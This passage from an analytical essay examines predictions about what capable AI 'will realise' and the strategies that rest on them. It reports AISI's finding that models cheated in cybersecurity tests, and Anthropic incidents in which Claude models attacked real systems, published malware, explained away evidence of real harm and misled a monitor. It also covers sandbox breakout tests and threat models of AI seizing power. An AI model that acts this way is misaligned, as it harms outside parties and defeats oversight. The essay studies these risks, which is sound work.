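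*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests. Every model it analysed tried to cheat some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems that weren't part of the exercise. AISI thinks the rate depends substantially on how developers trained each model. It warns that its monitor may have missed some cases.

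When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they called their cheating wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. But AISI also found cases where a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

### Claude models that disregarded evidence of real harm

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise gave a model a fictional scenario, a target to break into and secret information to find. The designers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

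Anthropic first described the incidents in July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have attacked real targets while believing the targets were simulated. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and revised this explanation. Anthropic now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly.

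In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository from which most users of the Python programming language install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked access details, which the model then used to enter a real security company's database.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that these systems were real. It remarked that one website's setup, judging by its defences, "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing the software on the real site would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation and carried on. When security companies' scanners later installed its software, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

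To test whether Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each piece separately to other copies of the model. These copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described new evidence as real after 1% of its actions, treated it as part of the simulation after 72%, and didn't address the question after the other 27%. So the model was able to interpret the evidence correctly, but interpreted it differently in the middle of its task.

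Anthropic also paused copies of the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with different evidence. With clearer signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said so, or at least hedged, just before committing to its plan rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays with or without the clearer signs. It stopped using its original route only when told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

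When the model conceded some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were part of the exercise came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it took three more steps after the reminder. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum contributed to the biased reasoning, in that the model continued partly because it had already started.

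Mythos 5 may have sincerely misread the evidence, or it may have suspected the truth and avoided the conclusion because accepting it would have meant stopping. Tools for examining its internal activity found some signs of doubt that it didn't express, but these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive. Either way, a very capable model failed to act on something it could easily have worked out.

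Mythos 5's reasoning also misled another AI. Anthropic tested a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when it saw only the instructions, actions and results.

The other models failed to draw different conclusions:

- **An internal research model** spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, and decided that it was a complete replica. It later broke into another organisation's system, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed the incident from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays.
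- **Claude Opus 4.7** knew that it was attacking a real company, which had almost the same name as its fictional target. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions weren't authorised.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times. It also went on to break into an outside system, which it took to be part of the exercise.

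Different interventions would have stopped different models, depending on what each had failed to conclude. Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real, so further evidence of this made no difference. It interacted with the company's systems in about 69% of replays, but this fell to 23% when it saw a notice that access was forbidden, and to zero when it was explicitly told not to interact with them. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a way to give up without penalty, the model gave up in every replay that started from the point where its original target disappeared. It had apparently been looking for new targets partly because it had no good way to stop.

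These incidents count against the idea that an able AI will draw every important conclusion its evidence supports. They also suggest that an AI may be less likely to reach a conclusion if it would then have to abandon its task. If so, an AI may realise "people can switch me off", which helps it finish the task, more easily than "this isn't what they wanted", which gets in the way. Similarly, Stanovich and West found that abler students were no better at judging evidence against their own side. But four incidents in one kind of exercise aren't enough to establish a general rule about AI.

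Anthropic also recreated the situation in simulations with several models. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for the older Opus 4.6 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, the most capable of them. So the rate didn't rise or fall steadily with ability. The percentages are unreliable guides to ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and because a model that decided it was in a simulation was right this time.

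Anthropic also gave the models simulated tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a restricted environment. Attempts to break out ranged from 70% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0% for Mythos 5.1, so a highly able model won't necessarily overstep its limits. But a model that is good at recognising tests may behave better in them than elsewhere, which makes Mythos 5.1's low rate somewhat less reassuring.

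### The findings under the six assumptions

| Assumption | Evidence from people and models |
|---|---|
| Truth | Keeping one's points pays in a single round, but groups that did so earned less over ten rounds. |
| Access | Mythos 5 had ample evidence that its targets were real. The players in the common-fund game didn't know how many rounds there would be. |
| Ability | Abler students resisted bad arguments better, larger models distinguished tests more clearly, and o3 could explain why its shortcut was wrong. |
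| Attention | Abler students missed many biases that nothing prompted them to look for. Mythos 5 misread evidence during its task that other copies read correctly. |
| Motivation | Ethicists didn't behave clearly better than other professors, and o3 cheated despite instructions not to. Abler models expressed more aversion to changes in their values, but also to coercive power. |
| Timing | Mythos 5 became less willing to admit possible harm as it went on. The internal research model recognised a real company only after it had broken into a system. |

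There is fairly good evidence that greater ability brings understanding of some subjects. There is much less evidence that it brings attention, or the motivation to act on that understanding.

Most comparisons between models also can't isolate the effect of ability, because developers change the training at the same time. A newer model may have more parameters, different data and new training in following instructions. If it cheats less than its predecessor, any of these could be the reason.

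Experiments that start with the same model are more informative. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason for longer, its training stayed the same, so the extra reasoning must have caused the fall in cooperation. Anthropic changed the training instead. It took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued the training in two ways. The two resulting versions shared most of their training, but one had more exercises designed to teach the model appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. That version was less likely to explain away evidence that it should stop. It averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

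## When can such a prediction support a strategy?

Training affects how a model responds to evidence that it should stop, so anyone planning for a new AI needs to know more than how intelligent it is. The simplest way to fix a prediction that a "sufficiently intelligent" AI "will realise" something is to replace "sufficiently intelligent" with the particular abilities the prediction depends on, because evaluators can test for those.

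### Naming the abilities

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes this approach in arguing that AI could permanently disempower humanity. By "more intelligent than humans" he means only better at things such as planning, learning and communicating, and he says readers who dislike the word can use the list instead. He accepts that intelligence in this sense has many dimensions, but notes that houses do too, and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack.

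He also gives an example of how the general word can mislead. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. An advantage in intelligence therefore seems to bring control only if it includes the right abilities. This weakens the argument, which people sometimes make, that a more intelligent AI would control our fate because we control the fate of chimpanzees by being more intelligent.

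Carlsmith's argument is about AI with three properties. An AI has *advanced capabilities* if it outperforms the best people at tasks that bring significant power today, such as research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. It does *agentic planning* if it makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. It has *strategic awareness* if that model is good enough for it to work out what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

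An AI can have one of these properties without the others. The Go program AlphaGo plans agentically, but it models only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't doing agentic planning if it doesn't use the plan to pursue any objective.

Carlsmith suggests a rough standard for strategic awareness. The AI should be able to say, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it should use that knowledge when it plans. Evaluators can test the knowledge by asking the AI questions. To test whether the warehouse AI uses it, they could give it the same week's orders twice, mentioning in one copy that engineers will switch it off on Wednesday. If it moves Wednesday's parcels to Tuesday only in that copy, it has planned around the shutdown without being asked about it.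 Moving parcels is harmless, so this still wouldn't show whether the AI would disable its off switch.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" an AI might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Evaluators can compare an AI with human experts on most of these. This would show what the AI could do if it tried, but not whether it has noticed any reason to try.

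Yudkowsky's "advanced agent properties" link abilities to particular safety problems. The off-switch becomes a problem when an AI has big-picture strategic awareness and can also plan across several fields. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can learn from the other to build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. Evaluators could test for this kind of planning with tasks that can't be solved using knowledge from a single field. Yudkowsky adds that if a program is enclosing a star to collect its energy, its actions matter whether or not we call it intelligent. He also warns that people may need to solve a safety problem before an AI acquires the ability that causes it, so a test that detects the ability when it first appears may come too late.

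*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks Carlsmith's argument down further. It treats as separate claims that some AI systems will know they are AI and whether they are in training or in use, that some will have bad goals, and that some of those will seek power. This is helpful because the evidence differs for each claim. A model's skill at recognising tests is evidence about the first, but we learn almost nothing from it about the model's goals.

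AI developers' safety frameworks also set thresholds for specific abilities and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, for example, had a threshold for a model that could understand its own deployment and evade basic oversight well enough that the company couldn't rule out the model undermining human control. An evaluator can look for those abilities without deciding whether the model is superintelligent.

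No list of abilities will exactly separate dangerous AI systems from the rest. Carlsmith deliberately includes some systems that might not be very threatening, and says he has yet to hear of a good threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger. How much power a skill brings also depends on the world around it. Hacking skill, for example, brings less power if most important systems are secure.

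Naming the abilities mainly helps to justify the assumptions about access and ability, and well-designed tests can help to justify the assumption about attention. We still need separate reasons to think that what the AI is supposed to realise is true, that the AI will be motivated to act on it, and that this will happen at a time that matters.

### How likely does the prediction have to be?

Suppose the warehouse engineers have confirmed that their AI has read a floor plan showing the off-switch. This settles the assumption about access and leaves five others. If these are independent and each is 90% likely, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. I made up the 90% to show how the calculation works.

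The assumptions are probably not independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI understands the world broadly, and that each assumption is 99% likely if it does and 54% likely if it doesn't. Each assumption is still 90% likely overall, but they now tend to fail together, so the probability that all five hold rises to 77%.

| How the five assumptions are related | Chance that all five hold |
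|---|---|
| At most one of them can fail | 50% |
| Independent | 59% |
| They share a cause, as in the example | 77% |
| They all hold or all fail together | 90% |

However closely the assumptions are related, the prediction can't be more likely than its least likely assumption.

Whether 59% is enough to justify an action depends on how much the action costs and how large a loss it prevents. Suppose the AI's owners would lose $1 million if it disabled the switch, and could prevent this by spending $100,000 to move the switch out of its reach. The expected loss is $590,000, so moving the switch is worth it, and would be even if the probability were only 11%. If moving the switch cost $700,000, however, 59% would not be enough.

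Now suppose the prediction is hopeful, that the AI will realise its owners don't want it to send out empty boxes and will stop. If the owners cancel their inspections because of this prediction, they have a 41% chance of being wrong. They would need far better evidence to rely on it for safety. For five independent assumptions to give 99% confidence, each would have to be about 99.8% likely.

Relying on a frightening prediction is equally risky. If the owners leave the control room unlocked because they expect the AI to realise that guards would switch it off for going in, they are relying on it to draw that conclusion and to care about being switched off.

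Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the six premises in his own argument. He thought it about 65% likely that AI with his three properties would be possible and affordable by 2070. To allow for dependence between the premises, he estimated the probability of each later one assuming the earlier ones were true. This gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. He called the chance "disturbingly substantive". That is reasonable, because even a 5% chance of permanently losing control of the future is a reason to take precautions, although he thought the catastrophe probably wouldn't happen by then.

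### Five strategies and the predictions they need

| Strategy | Prediction it needs | If the prediction is false |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI to find and follow moral truth | AI will discover what is right and act on it in time, and this will be good for us | Nothing else protects us |
| Bargain with AI or give it rights | AI will see that cooperation pays, and it will go on paying | AI has more resources to use against us |
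| Use AI for safety research | AI becomes good at this research well before it becomes dangerous | We are relying on dangerous AI to make AI safe |
| Limit AI's power | AI won't find a way around the limits in time | The limits make people overconfident |
| Prohibit superintelligence | It would probably be disastrous, or nobody can yet show that it would be safe | People go without its benefits while the ban lasts |

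### Trusting AI to be moral

The first strategy works only if all six assumptions hold for a moral discovery and the true morality favours our survival. A defender can dismiss any badly behaved AI as not yet intelligent enough, so a company that relied on this strategy might learn of its mistake only from an AI that it could no longer control.

Häggström doubts that morality would rescue us in this way, but he thinks we should give the idea some probability. He argues that this lowers the risk without removing it. If the risk of catastrophe would be 20% with no possibility of rescue, and there is a 30% chance that a sufficiently intelligent AI is bound to discover morality and spare us, the risk falls to 70% of 20%, or 14%. Häggström concludes that the standard argument for existential risk still holds, because its conclusion is only that there is a risk, meaning any probability above zero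 that something will go wrong.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the mere possibility of moral insight makes superintelligence safe. But a mere possibility isn't enough to choose between policies with serious downsides. Building a superintelligence might lead to our extinction, and refusing to build one might leave us unable to stop a terrible pandemic. Both are possible, so we need to know roughly how likely each is and what we would lose under each policy.

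Häggström partly anticipates this. He is wary of calling a risk "nonzero" because people tend to hear "very small", and he says he isn't making an argument like Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. He estimates roughly a 10% chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which would justify some very expensive precautions. But the 10% comes from his wider assessment of AI, not from the argument about moral uncertainty, so people who think the true figure is one in a million can accept that argument and still reject the precautions.

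### Bargaining with AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits. They argue that an AI that can gain from trade has less reason to fight us. This could work even if its goals were quite different from ours. People can also make the offer explicitly, so the AI doesn't have to think of cooperation by itself.

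The strategy's main weakness is that the prediction it relies on may not be true. Suppose trading with us is worth 100 to an AI by its own standards, while seizing power would be worth 1,000 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The AI does better by trading as long as its chance of success is below 10%. If rights make trade worth 400, that threshold rises to 40%, but above it the AI still does better by trying to seize power.

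Anyone proposing a bargain with an AI needs to explain what will keep the AI's chance of seizing power low or the value of trade high. If the AI no longer benefits from cooperating, its money and contracts may make it harder to stop. People would also have to make promises that the AI has reason to believe, because an AI that expects us to take back its property next year gains little from owning it now.

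### The order in which abilities arrive

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI Safety* discusses using AI to make AI safer while it is capable enough to help a great deal but not to overcome our safeguards and take control. Whether such a period exists depends on the order in which AI acquires abilities. If AI becomes good at hacking and deception before it becomes good at safety research, we may never be able to use its research safely.

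The gap also has to be long enough for researchers to finish the work. Suppose AI becomes useful for safety research next year and dangerous two years after that. If researchers need three years with its help to solve the main problems, they won't finish in time, even though the abilities arrived in the right order.

Developers can influence the order in which an AI gains abilities, because abilities are uneven and depend on training. For instance, they could train a model to find flaws in experiments and not train it to break into computers. Carlsmith's 2021 report gives this approach some support. He points out that many tasks, such as translating languages and classifying proteins, don't seem to require agentic planning or strategic awareness, at least at the levels of performance AI had reached then. An AI might do a lot of useful research without either.

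But Carlsmith also gives reasons to expect these abilities to arrive together. Agentic planning and strategic awareness are useful for many of the tasks we want AI to do, and training an AI that has them may be the most efficient way to get those tasks done. The overlap may be especially large in safety research, because an AI that is good at designing tests for deception has to understand how a deceptive AI would try to pass them.

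The evidence so far is mixed. In 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems, but AI agents fell far short of human researchers at inventing a training method. However, safety research also includes much work that requires less invention, such as reading transcripts and looking for cheating, and AI monitors already do some of it. These monitors make mistakes. For example, Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of them.

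If the prediction about order is wrong, we may not find out immediately, because an AI trying to stay in control could do most of its research honestly and leave one flaw in a safeguard. People are best protected where they can check the results independently. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, for instance, but nobody has a similar way to check an argument that a new training method will make AI honest.

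### Limiting power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that we should worry about how much power AI has, not how intelligent it is. A more recent version of the idea comes from Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk defines control as the set of actions that an AI can take with its current permissions, tools and physical access, and gives this formula for its real-world impact:

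impact = I × K × C + K × C + C

I, K and C are the AI's intelligence, relevant knowledge and control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term is included because an agent can follow a recipe without much intelligence, and the third because someone in charge of an army can do great harm without much understanding. If an AI has an intelligence of 1, knowledge of 0.5 and control of 0.1, its impact is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1, or 0.2. Halving its intelligence reduces this to 0.175, but halving its control reduces it to 0.1.

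The formula clarifies Luuk's view but isn't evidence for it, because control appears in every term, so reducing control was bound to have the larger effect. The example also holds control fixed when intelligence changes, but an intelligent AI might gain control by hacking or persuading people.

Luuk deals with that possibility in a separate chain of conditions for a rapid catastrophe. A superintelligent AI must exist, already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, and quickly turn this knowledge into control. The knowledge and control together must be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the AI must then misuse them quickly. Luuk thinks the AI often couldn't acquire the knowledge quickly, at least for new physical technologies, because experiments take time. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012.

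To estimate how much intelligence speeds up discovery, Luuk simulated agents that test hypotheses one at a time. With probability β, an agent picks the most useful hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, the chance that its next pick is useful is:

β + (1 − β) × r

If a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, an agent with a β of 0.9 picks a useful one 91% of the time, and an agent with a β of 0.1 does so 19% of the time. The more intelligent agent is therefore 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows when useful hypotheses are rarer, but never exceeds a factor of 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Luuk infers that the benefit of intelligence is limited, however hard the task is.

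This limit assumes that the less intelligent agent has at least a 10% chance of picking the best hypothesis on any task, which may be false for the hardest problems. If its chance on a very hard problem were one in a million, the limit would be close to a million. The simulation also assumes that intelligence doesn't make testing faster, but a clever researcher may design one experiment that rules out a thousand hypotheses. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation isn't an empirical model of real AI systems.

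In the simulated digital world, requiring approval for some steps cut the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. For example, if the two agents would take 10 and 86 days without approvals, and approvals add 32 days to each, they would take 42 and 118 days. The more intelligent agent is still much faster, but people have an extra month to notice what it is doing, and the delay helps only if someone uses that time.

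Limiting an AI's power has an important advantage over the other strategies, because it doesn't require us to know what the AI will realise. An AI that can't reach its off-switch can't disable it, even if it has worked out what the switch does. But the strategy does require us to predict that the AI won't find a way around the limits, and that prediction is hard to support when the AI may think of methods that we can't.

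Luuk considers the view that every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find. Luuk accepts that if this is true, limiting the AI's control is ultimately futile, and we can rely only on giving it good goals. But Luuk denies that this follows from superintelligence alone. The AI would have to find the flaw, have the information and permissions to exploit it, and act before anyone responded, and each of these depends on the particular system. I think this is right, and engineers can make the AI less likely to succeed by requiring two people with physical keys to approve the most dangerous actions.

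The limits are weakest where everything happens on computers, as with automatic bank transfers, because an AI can experiment and act within seconds. Businesses also have a reason to remove approvals, which slow work down. And people can believe in a limit that doesn't exist, as the designers of Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises did.

Luuk argues that limiting an AI's intelligence is a worse option than limiting its control. If an AI improves quickly, nobody will be able to reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, there is time for limits on control to work. This is a fair objection to weakening an AI that is already running, but not to a ban on building one. Luuk can object to a ban only on the grounds that developers want useful systems and that somebody else may build the AI anyway.

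### Prohibition

Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt because they predict that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, almost any sacrifice to prevent this is justified. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, rests on a much weaker claim. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably". Someone can sign it just because they think nobody can yet show that a superintelligence would be safe, without predicting what it would realise.

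Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that Russell, who signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Being wrong does less harm if governments can lift the prohibition later. But scientists would have to agree that a superintelligence would be safe before anyone had built one. If tests on weaker systems can't show whether it would be, a temporary prohibition could become permanent.

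A prohibition also depends on predictions about people. Governments have to detect and stop secret projects, and a ban in one country may only give an advantage to less careful developers elsewhere. A ban on superintelligence also doesn't cover every dangerous AI. Carlsmith's argument requires AI that outperforms people at some tasks that bring power, and he says such AI doesn't have to be superintelligent.

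### What counts as superintelligence in policy?

To enforce a prohibition, officials need a definition of what it prohibits. The *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin, writing for the Future of Life Institute, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. An AI that outperformed all humans at 60% of cognitive tasks would be superintelligent by Hardin's definition but not by the statement's.

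In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence in the United States. The bill "faces long odds" in Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines an AI as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. An AI is also superintelligent if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

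The part about human performance sets a much lower threshold than the statement does. An AI only has to *match* people across a *broad range* of tasks, and some of the models available in 2026 arguably do. The part about disempowerment refers to the ability we fear, so it would cover a dangerous AI that was poor at most other things. But nobody can test for that ability directly without risking the disaster the law is meant to prevent.

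The bill would therefore also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Evaluators can test for all three, which is the main benefit of naming abilities. But a poker program that bluffs can deceive people, so the law would need to specify the kind and degree of deception it covers.

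The same month, President Donald Trump made the word much broader by signing Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. As the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the order changes the name but not the technologies that federal law covers. It keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which includes a spam filter because it covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set.

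| Source of the definition | Is a spam filter superintelligent? | Is an AI that could disempower humanity but is worse than people at most tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | No |
| Hardin | No | No |
| Sanders and Casar | No | Yes |
| The executive order | Yes | Yes |

The order gave Trump's science adviser until 28 November 2026 to propose a new legal definition, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Some agencies were still using "AI" in December, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

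Using the word this broadly makes it easy to draw bad inferences. If an official report says that hospitals have used Super Intelligence safely for years, this may be true of programs that read X-rays, but it is not evidence that the AI Bostrom or the statement's signatories have in mind would be safe. People can also appear to disagree more than they do. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and Trump wants America to win the race for it, but Trump uses the word for all AI, and Casar has said their bill would not pause all AI systems.

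A government can also avoid the word and use a test score. Under another Trump administration policy, US agencies are to develop a secret benchmark for deciding which models count as "frontier", according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers can ask whether a model in development is likely to qualify. Secrecy makes it harder for them to train a model to score just below the threshold, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the benchmark measures the abilities that make a model dangerous.
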